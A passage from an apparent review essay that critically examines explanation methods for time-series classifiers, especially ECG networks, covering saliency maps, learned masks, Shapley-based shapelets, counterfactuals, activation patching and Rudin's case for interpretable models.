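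Ratings also don't show whether maps improve decisions. According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, clinicians often regard ECG maps as reassurance and rarely change how they treat patients because of them. Similarly, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose diagnostic accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The review treats the last difference as no improvement. When the explanations led surgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong.

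Clinicians may also be unable to recognize the evidence that a network uses. *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor* reports an experiment with a network that estimates age from an ECG. Three doctors saw 134 pairs of ECGs, each from two people of the same age. In each pair, the network had overestimated one person's age by more than eight years and underestimated the other's by more than eight years. The doctors' majority vote on which ECG had the higher age estimate was not significantly better than chance. Their accuracy was 64.4% before feedback and 45.5% afterwards. Doctors shown a faithful map of the evidence this network used might well rate that evidence as irrelevant.

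### The right place for an unknown reason

A map can mark the right part of a heartbeat without showing why the network used it, as Arends and colleagues noted about marked T waves. The reason can matter to a doctor, because tall, narrow T waves can be a sign of too much potassium in the blood, while a long QT interval, which runs from the start of the main spike to the end of the T wave, can be a side effect of a drug.

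Suppose the T wave is a smooth bump $g$ that usually peaks at time $\tau_0$. A simple linear model could measure its height or its delay with

$$f_{\text{height}} = \sum_t g(t-\tau_0)\,x(t), \qquad f_{\text{delay}} = -\sum_t g'(t-\tau_0)\,x(t)$$

The gradient of each score is its list of weights. For the height score, the gradient is positive across the whole wave. For the delay score, it is negative where the wave normally rises and positive where it falls, because a late wave is lower than usual at first and higher at the end. A detailed map that keeps the signs would show this difference. But many maps show only absolute values, and Grad-CAM is often too coarse to separate the two halves of the wave. On such maps, both models appear to use the T wave.

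To find the reason, an analyst could make the T wave taller without moving it, then delay it without changing its height, and compare the scores.

Researchers sometimes trust a model because its explanations highlight the expected part of the signal. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* describes a network that distinguishes between causes of a fast heart rhythm in the upper chambers. Its maps highlighted the activity of those chambers and not the QRS complex, and the paper presents this as a reason for greater confidence in clinical use. If the maps are faithful, they make some shortcuts less likely. But all the data came from one hospital with one recording system, and a quirk of that system could affect the highlighted waves as easily as the rest of the signal.

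Jia, Zhu and Lv (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, warn that an appealing heatmap can lead clinicians to accept a wrong classification. They give no data on how often this happens.

### How selected examples invite confirmation bias

Researchers tend to look for a fault when a map marks an unexpected place, but they may stop looking when it marks the place they expected. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence for what one already believes. Showing only selected examples makes the problem worse. If only 100 of 1,000 ECG maps looked medically sensible, a paper could still take all its figures from those 100.

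Even an honest selection of examples can hide a model's shortcuts. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, two physicians examined maps from a network that determines a person's sex from an ECG. They did not know the patients' sex and first judged the maps independently, both good precautions. But for the closest examination, the researchers chose the 15 maps from normal ECGs that the network had classified with the highest certainty. A shortcut that fails on unusual patients would be more likely to show up among the uncertain and wrong predictions. The arrhythmia study's attribution shares have the same weakness, because they are averaged only over correctly classified beats.

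A simple precaution is to draw the examples at random, with a fixed number of wrong predictions, before anyone sees the maps. Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, choose examples by rule instead. Their software ranks stretches of a series by stated measures of importance, such as a steep trend or a value outside the normal range, then picks stretches that differ from each other. The researchers report that participants who saw these examples in a stock-forecasting study better understood the model's overall behavior. Such a rule still depends on someone's choice of measures, but it leaves less room to pick flattering cases.

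### Predicting answers and catching mistakes

Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, in *XAI for Time Series Classification*, tested whether examples help people predict a network's answers. Their 65 volunteers were students in a university informatics course or informatics researchers, with no known experience in time series classification. One group saw six prototypes (typical series from the dataset), three for each class. A second group also saw a counterfactual for each prototype, which is a similar series that the network assigned to the other class. A third group could also edit the series and watch the network's answer change. Everyone then predicted the network's answers for ten new series from each of up to three datasets.

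| Explanations | Power demand | Pedestrian counts | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Prototypes, counterfactuals and editing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

The extra explanations didn't help overall and may have done harm, though the evidence of harm is weak. The gap between the first and third groups would be about 2.3 standard errors if all 1,670 answers were independent, but each person gave up to 30 of them. All three groups also spent about 16 minutes on the task, so those with more material had less time for each part. Håvardstun and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that some users saw exceptions to a good rule of thumb while editing and so abandoned it.

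The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the prototypes helped. The test series were also real. If the network classified most of them correctly, a participant who had learned to tell summer from winter power demand would have predicted its answers well without learning anything about its weaknesses.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more control because they simulated both the series and the classifier. Each of their 200 participants saw heatmaps that overlapped with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more series. They were less accurate with 70% or 55% overlap than with fully correct maps, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

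So correctness matters but isn't enough. Even with fully correct maps, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Participants' ratings in the final survey were related to their accuracy only when the maps were fully correct. In practice, users rarely know how correct a map is and may not notice that they have misunderstood the classifier.

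None of these experiments measured whether explanations help people catch a classifier's mistakes, which is probably what a hospital most needs to know. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) measured this on a task outside time series. Participants saw similar examples, chosen in one of two ways, and rated how correct each prediction was. With the better selection, they rated wrong predictions 2.49 on average instead of 2.83, and rated correct predictions about the same (4.33 and 4.35). A similar trial with ECGs could show clinicians both right and wrong diagnoses, with and without maps, and count the errors they catch.

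Such a trial would be good evidence that the maps are useful, but it wouldn't establish that they are faithful. In the arrhythmia study, misclassified beats tended to have weaker or more diffuse maps. Clinicians could use that as a warning even if the maps were unfaithful, like the users of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary random highlighter. Reports from applications can similarly show that engineers or doctors find a map practical, but people can act successfully on a false explanation if the prediction is right. A trial could partly separate usefulness from faithfulness by giving another group only the network's confidence score. If that group caught just as many errors, the locations marked on the maps would not have helped clinicians catch more.

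## Trials of newer post-hoc methods, including experiments inside the network

Most of the failures described so far have specific causes, such as unnatural replacement values or scores for isolated time steps, and newer post-hoc methods try to remove those causes. They usually beat older methods in their own papers, but often on tests that closely resemble what the new method computes. The clearest case is GRAIL, a method from October 2026, which beat twelve other methods on all six datasets when the test removed evidence the way GRAIL does, but came first on none of them when the test removed it differently.

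Earlier fixes such as temporal saliency rescaling, SEGAL and InteDisUX build on existing attribution methods. Most newer methods learn a new component, such as a mask, a second network or a set of typical shapes. Activation patching changes the network's internal values instead of its input.

### Learned masks and surrogate networks

Occlusion usually replaces values with a constant, which can leave abrupt gaps. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, proposed Dynamask, which fades each value into the average of its neighbors in time. The mask holds a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for channel $i$ at time step $t$, and the altered series is

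$$\tilde x_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\, x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\, \mu_{t,i}$$

where $\mu_{t,i}$ is the local average. For each series, gradient descent looks for the mask that minimizes

$$E(m) + \lambda_a \lVert \text{sort}(m) - r_a \rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} | m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i} |$$

The first term is the change in the network's output. In the second, $r_a$ is a list of zeros and ones with a share $a$ of ones, so this term pushes that share of the mask toward 1 and the rest toward 0. The third discourages sudden jumps in the mask over time. The user can look for the smallest share that still preserves the output, which avoids maps that mark nearly everything.

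Instead of a trained network, the first test used a formula that summed the squares of a known subset of the inputs. When only a few channels mattered, Dynamask and Integrated Gradients both had nearly perfect precision, but the area under the recall curve was 0.58 for Dynamask and 0.14 for Integrated Gradients.

This gap is weak evidence about faithfulness. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each relevant input a score of $x^2$, which is its true contribution. If recall is averaged over all thresholds on scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, the area equals the average score of the relevant inputs. Among 100 values from a normal distribution, the largest square is typically about seven times the average, so even exact scores would get about 0.14. Dynamask does better because its second term pushes every score toward 0 or 1. The test therefore favored such scores over ones that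 correctly reflected differences in importance.

In a second, fairer test, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a recurrent network on artificial series with three channels, only one of which determined the label at any moment. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to 87% of the inputs and Dynamask to 32%, close to the third that determined the label.

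The last test used a network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of measurements. Replacing the highest-scored values with their average over time changed the output most when the scores came from Dynamask, although even then the predicted class rarely changed. This test is partly independent of Dynamask's training, because the mask was trained to preserve the output and the test tries to disrupt it. But the replacement values are similar to those used in training.

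Dynamask fits a separate mask to each series. TimeX, from Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023) in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, learns to produce masks for a whole dataset by training a second network, or surrogate, on the masked series. Let $z_i$ be the original network's internal representation of series $i$, and $z'_i$ the surrogate's representation of the masked version. The main loss is

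$$\frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i,j} \big( \text{sim}(z_i, z_j) - \text{sim}(z'_i, z'_j) \big)^2$$

If the original network represents two heartbeats as similar, the surrogate should also represent them as similar when given only the highlighted parts. This is stricter than matching the predicted classes, and it discourages masks that work only because one altered series happens to produce the right output.

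But the loss doesn't determine which inputs the original network used. Suppose the network reads a feature from lead V1 of an ECG, and V2 shows the same feature. A surrogate that received only V2 could reproduce every similarity between patients, and the map would then mark the wrong lead.

### Scoring recurring shapes

A score for a single time step is hard to interpret, and removing isolated points leaves most of a wave intact. ShapeX, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SHAPEX*, scores whole stretches instead:

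1. Learn a small set of short curves, called shapelets, from the labeled training series. The training favors curves that help predict the label, closely match real stretches and differ from one another.
2. In a new series, find the stretches that match each shapelet.
3. Compute Shapley values for these stretches. To remove a stretch, draw a straight line between its two ends.

ShapeX uses the network only in its last step. The shapelets come from the data and its labels, so they show which patterns could help a classifier, not which ones this network uses. If the network relies on something that no shapelet captures, such as the overall noise level, ShapeX's explanation can't include it.

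This weakness affects the ECG test. The answer key marks the QRS complex, and the score is the area under the precision–recall curve.

| Method | Score on ECGs |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.418 |
| TimeX | 0.472 |
| TimeX++ (a later version of TimeX) | 0.660 |
| ShapeX's shapelet matches alone | 0.698 |
| ShapeX | 0.723 |

For the fourth row, Huang and colleagues used the shapelet matches directly as a map, without computing Shapley values. That map contains no information about the network, yet it beat TimeX++ and came close to the full method. The test therefore shows that ShapeX finds QRS complexes well, which makes its maps plausible, but it gives very little evidence about whether they are faithful.

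On four artificial datasets, ShapeX's area under the precision–recall curve was on average 58% higher than the runner-up's. TimeX and TimeX++ did much worse when the planted shape was no taller than the background, and Huang and colleagues suspect that both methods tend to mark extreme values.

They also ran a test on 112 public datasets that replaced the lowest-scored time steps first. The classifier's performance held up best on average with ShapeX's maps. This is better evidence, because the test uses the network's output and ShapeX doesn't optimize for it. But keeping the parts of a series that best distinguish the classes would probably preserve the performance of any accurate classifier. Running the same test with the shapelet matches alone would show how much the Shapley values add.

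### Removing learned components

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) addresses out-of-distribution inputs with a sparse autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns a series into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder network rebuilds the series from the list. Each number measures the strength of one learned component, such as a recurring pattern. To remove evidence, TimeSAE sets some of these numbers to zero and decodes the rest, which produces a complete series without an obvious gap.

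The training rewards rebuilding the series accurately from few active components. It also requires the classifier to give nearly the same output for the rebuilt series as for the original. Two further losses train the encoder to recognize new combinations of components and to separate different components' effects on the classifier's output.

With $c^-$ for the list of components after the relevant ones have been set to zero and $g$ for the decoder, the faithfulness score is

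$$\mathcal{F} = \lVert f(x) - f(g(c^-)) \rVert^2$$

TimeSAE scored highest on three of five datasets. CounTS, an earlier counterfactual method, scored slightly higher than TimeSAE on ECGs (1.86 against 1.78) and on a dataset of long jumps (1.89 against 1.86).

The score is not independent of the training. It uses TimeSAE's own components and decoder, and one of the losses concerns what happens to the output when those components change. Without that loss, the score fell from 2.12 to 1.91 in one experiment. (The paper labels this experiment as artificial data, but the full method's results are identical to those it gives for an energy dataset, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

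The formula also compares the altered series with the original instead of the rebuilt series, so any change in the classifier's output caused by rebuilding alone counts as faithfulness. TimeSAE scored 2.15 on the human activity data, but the squared distance between two sets of class probabilities can't exceed 2, so the outputs were presumably raw class scores, whose scale varies between classifiers. Switching off an equal number of random components as a comparison would make the results easier to interpret.

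Oublal and colleagues prove that TimeSAE ranks the effects of different changes correctly if its approximation error is small enough. Nobody can measure that error on real data, because that would require the true output for the series as it would have been without the component.

### Regenerating whole waves

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a heartbeat into the regions cardiologists use: the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and the background between them. It describes each region with a few features, such as its level, trend and peak height. To remove a feature, it draws a replacement value from other recordings, usually healthy ones. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth random curves, then generates a new region that fits these values and joins up with its neighbors.

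The scores are Owen values, a version of Shapley values that keeps the features of each region together. They can show that the network responded to the height of a wave and not its slope, whereas a map can mark the right place without showing why it mattered.

Menadjiev and colleagues tested every method in two ways. One test removed regions by regenerating them as GRAIL does, and the other by splicing in a neutral replacement. Both measured the rank correlation between the regions' scores and the change in the network's output when each region was removed.

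| Dataset | GRAIL, regenerated regions | Best of 12 other methods | GRAIL, neutral replacement | Best of 12 other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Artificial with extra variables | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| Single-lead ECG | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| ECG with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| FordA | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
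| Wafer | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

Menadjiev and colleagues write that GRAIL also performs best on real data under the second test, but eight of the twelve other methods did better on the single-lead ECGs.

Publishing both tests was still right, because the first alone would have made GRAIL look far superior. Neither result proves that GRAIL's scores are wrong. If a patient's T wave already looks normal, replacing it with another normal T wave barely changes the output, while flattening it might change the output a lot. GRAIL measures the effect of replacement, and most of its rivals measure something closer to the effect of flattening.

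The first effect seems more useful to a doctor, provided the generated waves are realistic. In a statistical check, however, the variation among the generated curves did not match that among real ones. GRAIL also depends on good region boundaries. When it had to find the regions of the single-lead ECGs by itself, its correlation in the first test fell from 0.828 to 0.496, below those of ten of the other methods.

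The strongest result in GRAIL's favor comes from a network that detects a thickened heart muscle from an ECG and the patient's age and sex. Over 40 ECGs, age had an average effect of 1.66 on the log-odds of the diagnosis, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex, and age was the most important input in 62.5% of cases. As a separate check, Menadjiev and colleagues replaced only the age with a typical value, which changed the log-odds by 1.15 on average. A map of the heartbeat alone could not have shown how heavily the network relied on age.

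### Does smoothing make a map less faithful?

Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, use a much simpler repair. An LSTM detects falls from the positions of 25 joints over 100 video frames. SHAP scores for neighboring frames often fluctuate, so Saleh and Tabatabaei replace each score with a moving average:

$$\tilde\phi_{i,t} = \frac{1}{2w+1} \sum_{k=t-w}^{t+w} \phi_{i,k}$$

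The paper uses "stability" to mean how little the scores change from one frame to the next within a single map, with the input, explainer and network all held fixed. Averaging improves this kind of stability even if the scores are meaningless. For independent random scores, a five-frame average reduces the mean squared jump between frames by a factor of 25. The paper compares the methods' stability only in words, rating plain SHAP "medium" and smoothed SHAP "high".

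Smoothing can make a map less faithful. If the network relies on a single frame, a five-frame average spreads that frame's score equally over five frames, four of which the network does not use.

In the deletion test, plain SHAP had an area under the curve of 0.89, where higher is better. Compared with plain SHAP, smoothing the scores with a three-frame average lowered the area to 0.85, but averaging over five frames raised it to 0.91 and over seven frames to 0.93. This is hard to explain if smoothing simply removes noise from the scores.

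Part of the gain from longer averages may come from the deletion test itself rather than from more faithful scores. As with Grad-CAM's coarse maps, neighboring scores are similar, so the test deletes longer unbroken stretches and removes more information. Saleh and Tabatabaei could check this by smoothing random scores in the same way. If the random scores also did better on the test, SHAP's improvement would be weak evidence of faithfulness. Saleh and Tabatabaei chose five frames over seven because the longer average can hide brief movements.

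### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations, which Håvardstun and colleagues showed to some of their volunteers, usually make the smallest change to a series that moves it to another class:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the class of } x' \text{ differs from the class of } x$$

If the network detects a delayed T wave, the counterfactual might show the same heartbeat with an earlier T wave, which is more informative than a highlighted region. Anyone with access to the network can also check the explanation by running the network on the counterfactual.

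But the smallest change is often useless to a person. Suppose the score is the sum of 5,000 values and exceeds the class boundary by 50. The smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers every value by 0.01, which changes the class but is invisible on a plot.

A counterfactual can also depend on classifier behavior that the training data do not support. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the new class without crossing a class boundary. The paper found that post-hoc methods can produce unjustified counterfactuals, which may lie in an isolated region that the classifier assigns to the new class even though no training data of that class are nearby.

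An unjustified counterfactual is still faithful in a narrow sense, because it does change the classifier's output. It might help a developer find weaknesses in the classifier, but a doctor could easily misread it as a statement about the disease.

Generative models can restrict the search to realistic signals. Jang, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *A novel XAI framework for explainable AI-ECG using generative counterfactual XAI (GCX)*, generate ECGs that gradually raise or lower a network's prediction. They report that the changes match known signs of potassium imbalance and atrial fibrillation.

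Realism makes it harder to tell which change affected the network's output. High potassium can make the T wave taller and the QRS complex wider. A generator trained on real ECGs may learn to change both together, even if the network responds to only one of them. The explanation could then match medical knowledge because of what the generator learned, rather than what the network uses. To tell the two apart, the analyst would have to make each change separately, which would make the ECGs somewhat less realistic.

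### Activation patching

All the methods so far change the input or learn from it. Activation patching instead overwrites some of a network's internal values, or activations, with values saved from a run on another input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classifies it as a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

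Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, applied the technique to a transformer with three layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which compute separate weighted averages over the time steps. The network identifies which of nine speakers pronounced a pair of Japanese vowels, from 12 channels and 25 time steps. The procedure is:

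1. Choose a "clean" series that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, and a "corrupt" series from the same speaker that it misclassifies.
2. Run the network on the clean series and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupt series, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved values. The later layers then continue as usual.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct speaker rises.

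The component can be all the attention heads in a layer, a single head or one head's output at one time step. Kalnāre and colleagues tested all three on one pair of series and repeated the analysis on a second pair. The table lists some of the changes in probability, with heads numbered 0 to 7.

| Overwritten component | First pair (starts at 0.11) | Second pair (starts at 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| All heads in the first layer | +0.89 | +0.67 |
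| All heads in the second layer | +0.87 | +0.41 |
| All heads in the third layer | +0.82 | +0.55 |
| Head 6 in the first layer | +0.68 | +0.15 |
| Head 3 in the first layer | +0.26 | +0.19 |

An attribution map could mark the same moments in the recording, but it couldn't show which head passes the information on or in which layer. Patching can also correct a misleading impression given by attention weights. In the first pair, head 6 gave most of its attention to a few time steps, especially near the end, but patching its output one step at a time had the largest effects at steps 1, 16, 21 and 23.

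The saved activations also come from a real series, which avoids having to choose a baseline. The combination is still artificial, because the later layers receive a mixture of activations from two series that perhaps no single input could produce.

### What patching can miss

The two pairs suggest different explanations. Head 6 was by far the most effective in the first pair, but head 3 was slightly better in the second, and two other first-layer heads lowered the probability. Only the importance of the first layer as a whole was consistent across both pairs. The network misclassified just nine of the 370 test series (97.6% accuracy), and two of those mistakes can't establish how it usually works.

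The effects of separate patches also don't sum to the effect of patching the same components together. Patching head 6 at each of the 25 time steps separately raised the probability by a total of about 0.43, less than the 0.68 from patching the whole head. For the first layer's eight heads, the separate effects added up to 3.40, far more than the 0.89 from patching them all together. Several heads seem to restore the correct answer in overlapping ways.

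When heads overlap in function, patching from clean to corrupt can give a different answer from patching from corrupt to clean. Suppose the output is the larger of two heads' values, which are both 1 for the clean series and both 0 for the corrupt one. Copying either clean value into the corrupt run restores the output to 1, so each head looks decisive. Copying either corrupt value into the clean run leaves the output at 1, because the other head's value is still 1. Kalnāre and colleagues patched only from clean to corrupt, so their results show which heads can restore the correct class but not which heads are necessary for it.

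Patching step 21 of one recording into step 21 of another also assumes that the two steps correspond, but people speak at different speeds. Kalnāre and colleagues padded recordings shorter than 25 steps with zeros, so a late step might contain speech in one recording and padding in another. Some of the large effects near the end could therefore reflect the length of the recording instead of the speaker's voice.

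*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) found that in forecasting models, patching the feed-forward layers, which process each time step separately, restored more than patching attention on seven of eight datasets. The paper attributes this to a bias in the method, so comparing effects across different kinds of components doesn't show where the network constructed the information.

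The same paper also switched off attention in trained forecasting models and compared the loss of accuracy with that in new models trained without attention. On six datasets, the new models avoided 75 to 95% of the loss. The trained models relied on attention, but the task mostly didn't require it. Retraining therefore tests something different from an experiment on the existing network, as it did for the image networks retrained on damaged data.

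### Information that a network contains but may not use

Other studies examine the internal layers of time series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many datasets. In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) used linear probes, simple linear models that predict a known property of a series from a layer's activations. On artificial series, the probes could usually recover trends and sudden shifts in level from the early layers of two models, Chronos and MOMENT. Changes in variance became easier to recover in deeper layers. Frequencies and stretched or compressed time were the hardest to recover.

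Probing is useful for latent properties such as frequency. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. A layer could encode the trend of a series even if the rest of the network did not use it. Pandey and colleagues recommend causal probes for future work.

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, change the activations as well as reading them. They take the median activations for wavy series and subtract those for constant series, which gives a direction $S_i$ for each layer $i$. They then add a multiple of it to the layer's activations $h_i$ while the model runs:

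$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lambda S_i$$

If this makes the model's output wavier, the direction can influence the output. That doesn't show that the model uses that direction on ordinary series, especially if $\lambda$ is large enough to push the activations beyond their usual range.

*Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to Chronos's internal activations and removes single learned features in 392 separate experiments. Removing a feature that is active on an ordinary series tests more directly whether the model relies on it.

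Kalnāre and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on their classifier's activations. One feature responded most strongly to series from a single speaker, at moments when three channels peaked and a fourth dipped. They described how to amplify such a feature and measure the effect on the prediction, but did not report doing so. The feature may therefore correspond to something the classifier detects, but there is no reported test of whether it affects the classifier's decision.

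## The argument for building interpretability into the classifier

The methods in the previous section are meant to explain the classifier better without changing it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this is the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions, and that developers should use models people can understand from the start. Her argument is strong wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, but for raw signals such as ECGs, the existence of such a model is the part of her argument with the least evidence.

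### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. The argument has five steps:

1. An explanation is a second, simpler model of the black box. If it matched the black box completely, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.
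2. The user can't tell where. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, the user can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.
3. In high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, this can do serious harm.
4. An interpretable model of similar accuracy often exists.
5. Developers should therefore use the interpretable model.

The case for interpretable models does not cover every use of machine learning. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) say that interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions, such as advertising, or where a person can check the output, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart. They also say that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that people may decide not to.

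### Is an incomplete explanation wrong?

The first step is right about explanations that imitate the whole model. If a small decision tree gave the same output as a network for every possible ECG, a hospital could use the tree instead. But an attribution map describes a narrower property of one decision, and that description can be exactly right. The gradient, for example, is the true slope of the class score at one ECG, even though it leaves out how the network treats other ECGs. It is a mistake to use the gradient to answer a different question, such as what would happen if the P wave disappeared.

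Rudin proposes calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That would remove most of the inaccuracy, but an accurate summary can still leave out too much to be useful. Rudin's saliency maps for one photograph of a dog look essentially the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, but neither shows why it would assign one label rather than the other.

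Rudin also has a stronger objection, which applies even when an explanation model imitates the original model's predictions well. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin describes, so an explanation model that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately. Its explanation would then be that the original model predicted an arrest because the person was black, although the original model never used race.

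Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that a false representation can still produce understanding. They quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that scientific models and idealizations do this all the time. The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, yet it helps people understand gases. The comparison is fair, but physicists know roughly when the law fails, such as at very high pressure, while people who use attribution maps rarely know when those maps fail.

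### Can anyone find the errors?

Someone who can run the model can often find errors in a post-hoc explanation. If the explanation attributes a prediction to race, an analyst could change only the recorded race and see whether the prediction changes. A hospital that owns an ECG classifier could lower the T wave in a recording and check whether the score changes as the explanation implies. If an explanation model's output differs from the black box's in 10% of cases, those cases are even easier to find, because the analyst can compare the two outputs for every patient.

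People without that access are in a much worse position. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who receives only a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. They treat an explanation of case $x$ as a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to agree with the model $f$ within a region $R_x$ around the case. Its error is

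$$L(x) = \Pr\big[\, g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x \,\big]$$

where $x'$ is another case from the same population. To estimate this error, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside the region, and with many inputs the regions are often tiny. Suppose a region restricts 20 independent measurements to the middle half of their usual values. It then contains about one case in a million, so a sample of a million would provide roughly one case for checking that explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditing can require an exorbitant number of cases, although their framework covers LIME and gradient methods and not Shapley values.

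They suggest that fuller access to the model could overcome the problem. An analyst who can choose the inputs can generate as many series inside the region as needed. But the error above concerns real cases, so the generated series have to be realistic, which is also the difficulty with deletion tests.

Whether users can detect a bad explanation depends on who they are. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the people who provide and receive an explanation may have opposing interests. Developers can test explanations and discard bad ones, but a patient who wants to contest a decision usually can't, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient can do little more.

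### Harm, and the defense of post-hoc methods

Much of Rudin's evidence of harm concerns secrecy rather than explanations. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in them have affected bail decisions. But Rudin notes that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. The example is therefore a better argument for simple, open models than against explaining a neural network that a hospital can inspect.

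One of Rudin's own examples favors post-hoc methods, though it may overstate what they can do. A network for reading chest x-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. But Hatherley and colleagues cite a later study by Adebayo and others, which found that post-hoc methods may fail to detect such a shortcut when nobody already suspects it.

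Hatherley and colleagues give three reasons for using post-hoc explanations even though they don't replicate a model's reasoning. The explanations can help clinicians predict how the output will respond to a change in the input, make the clinician and the AI more accurate together, and help a clinician justify a decision, especially alongside information about how the developers built and tested the system. To support the claim about accuracy, Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists with AI assistance were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also had saliency maps. The maps made them more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

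Hatherley and colleagues also report evidence against post-hoc explanations. In some experiments, explanations made people more likely to rely on the machine without checking, and in one, people performed worse with explanations than without. In reply, they argue that human experts also give biased reasons that don't match how they reached their judgments, and that hospitals can reduce the risk, for example by making clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are useful but not a "silver bullet".

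This is a good answer to anyone who thinks post-hoc explanations are useless, but it doesn't answer Rudin, who wants to replace the black box. The radiology experiment only compared a black box with maps to one without them. Hatherley and colleagues also concede that a good justification may not be the actual reason for a decision. They imagine a manager who rejects a proposal because it threatens the manager's own role, but blames the budget. Finding more money wouldn't change the decision. An engineer who replaces a sensor that a map wrongly identified as the cause has the same problem.

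The evidence for interpretable models has a similar gap. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), eight medical professionals classified 100 EEGs with and without help from an interpretable network. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. But they saw the network's predictions as well as a similar EEG for comparison, so the study can't show how much the comparison contributed. A better trial would test clinicians with a black box alone, the same black box with maps, and an interpretable model.

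### Does an equally accurate interpretable model exist?

Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tabular data in which each column is meaningful by itself. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results and improving the data helped much more. Three rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

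A single sample of an ECG means very little by itself. In an appendix to her article, Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm affects performance on pixels and sound files. Rudin and colleagues put time series in the same category of raw data, and say that neural networks currently have an advantage on such data. They propose using interpretable neural networks, which they say don't lose accuracy.

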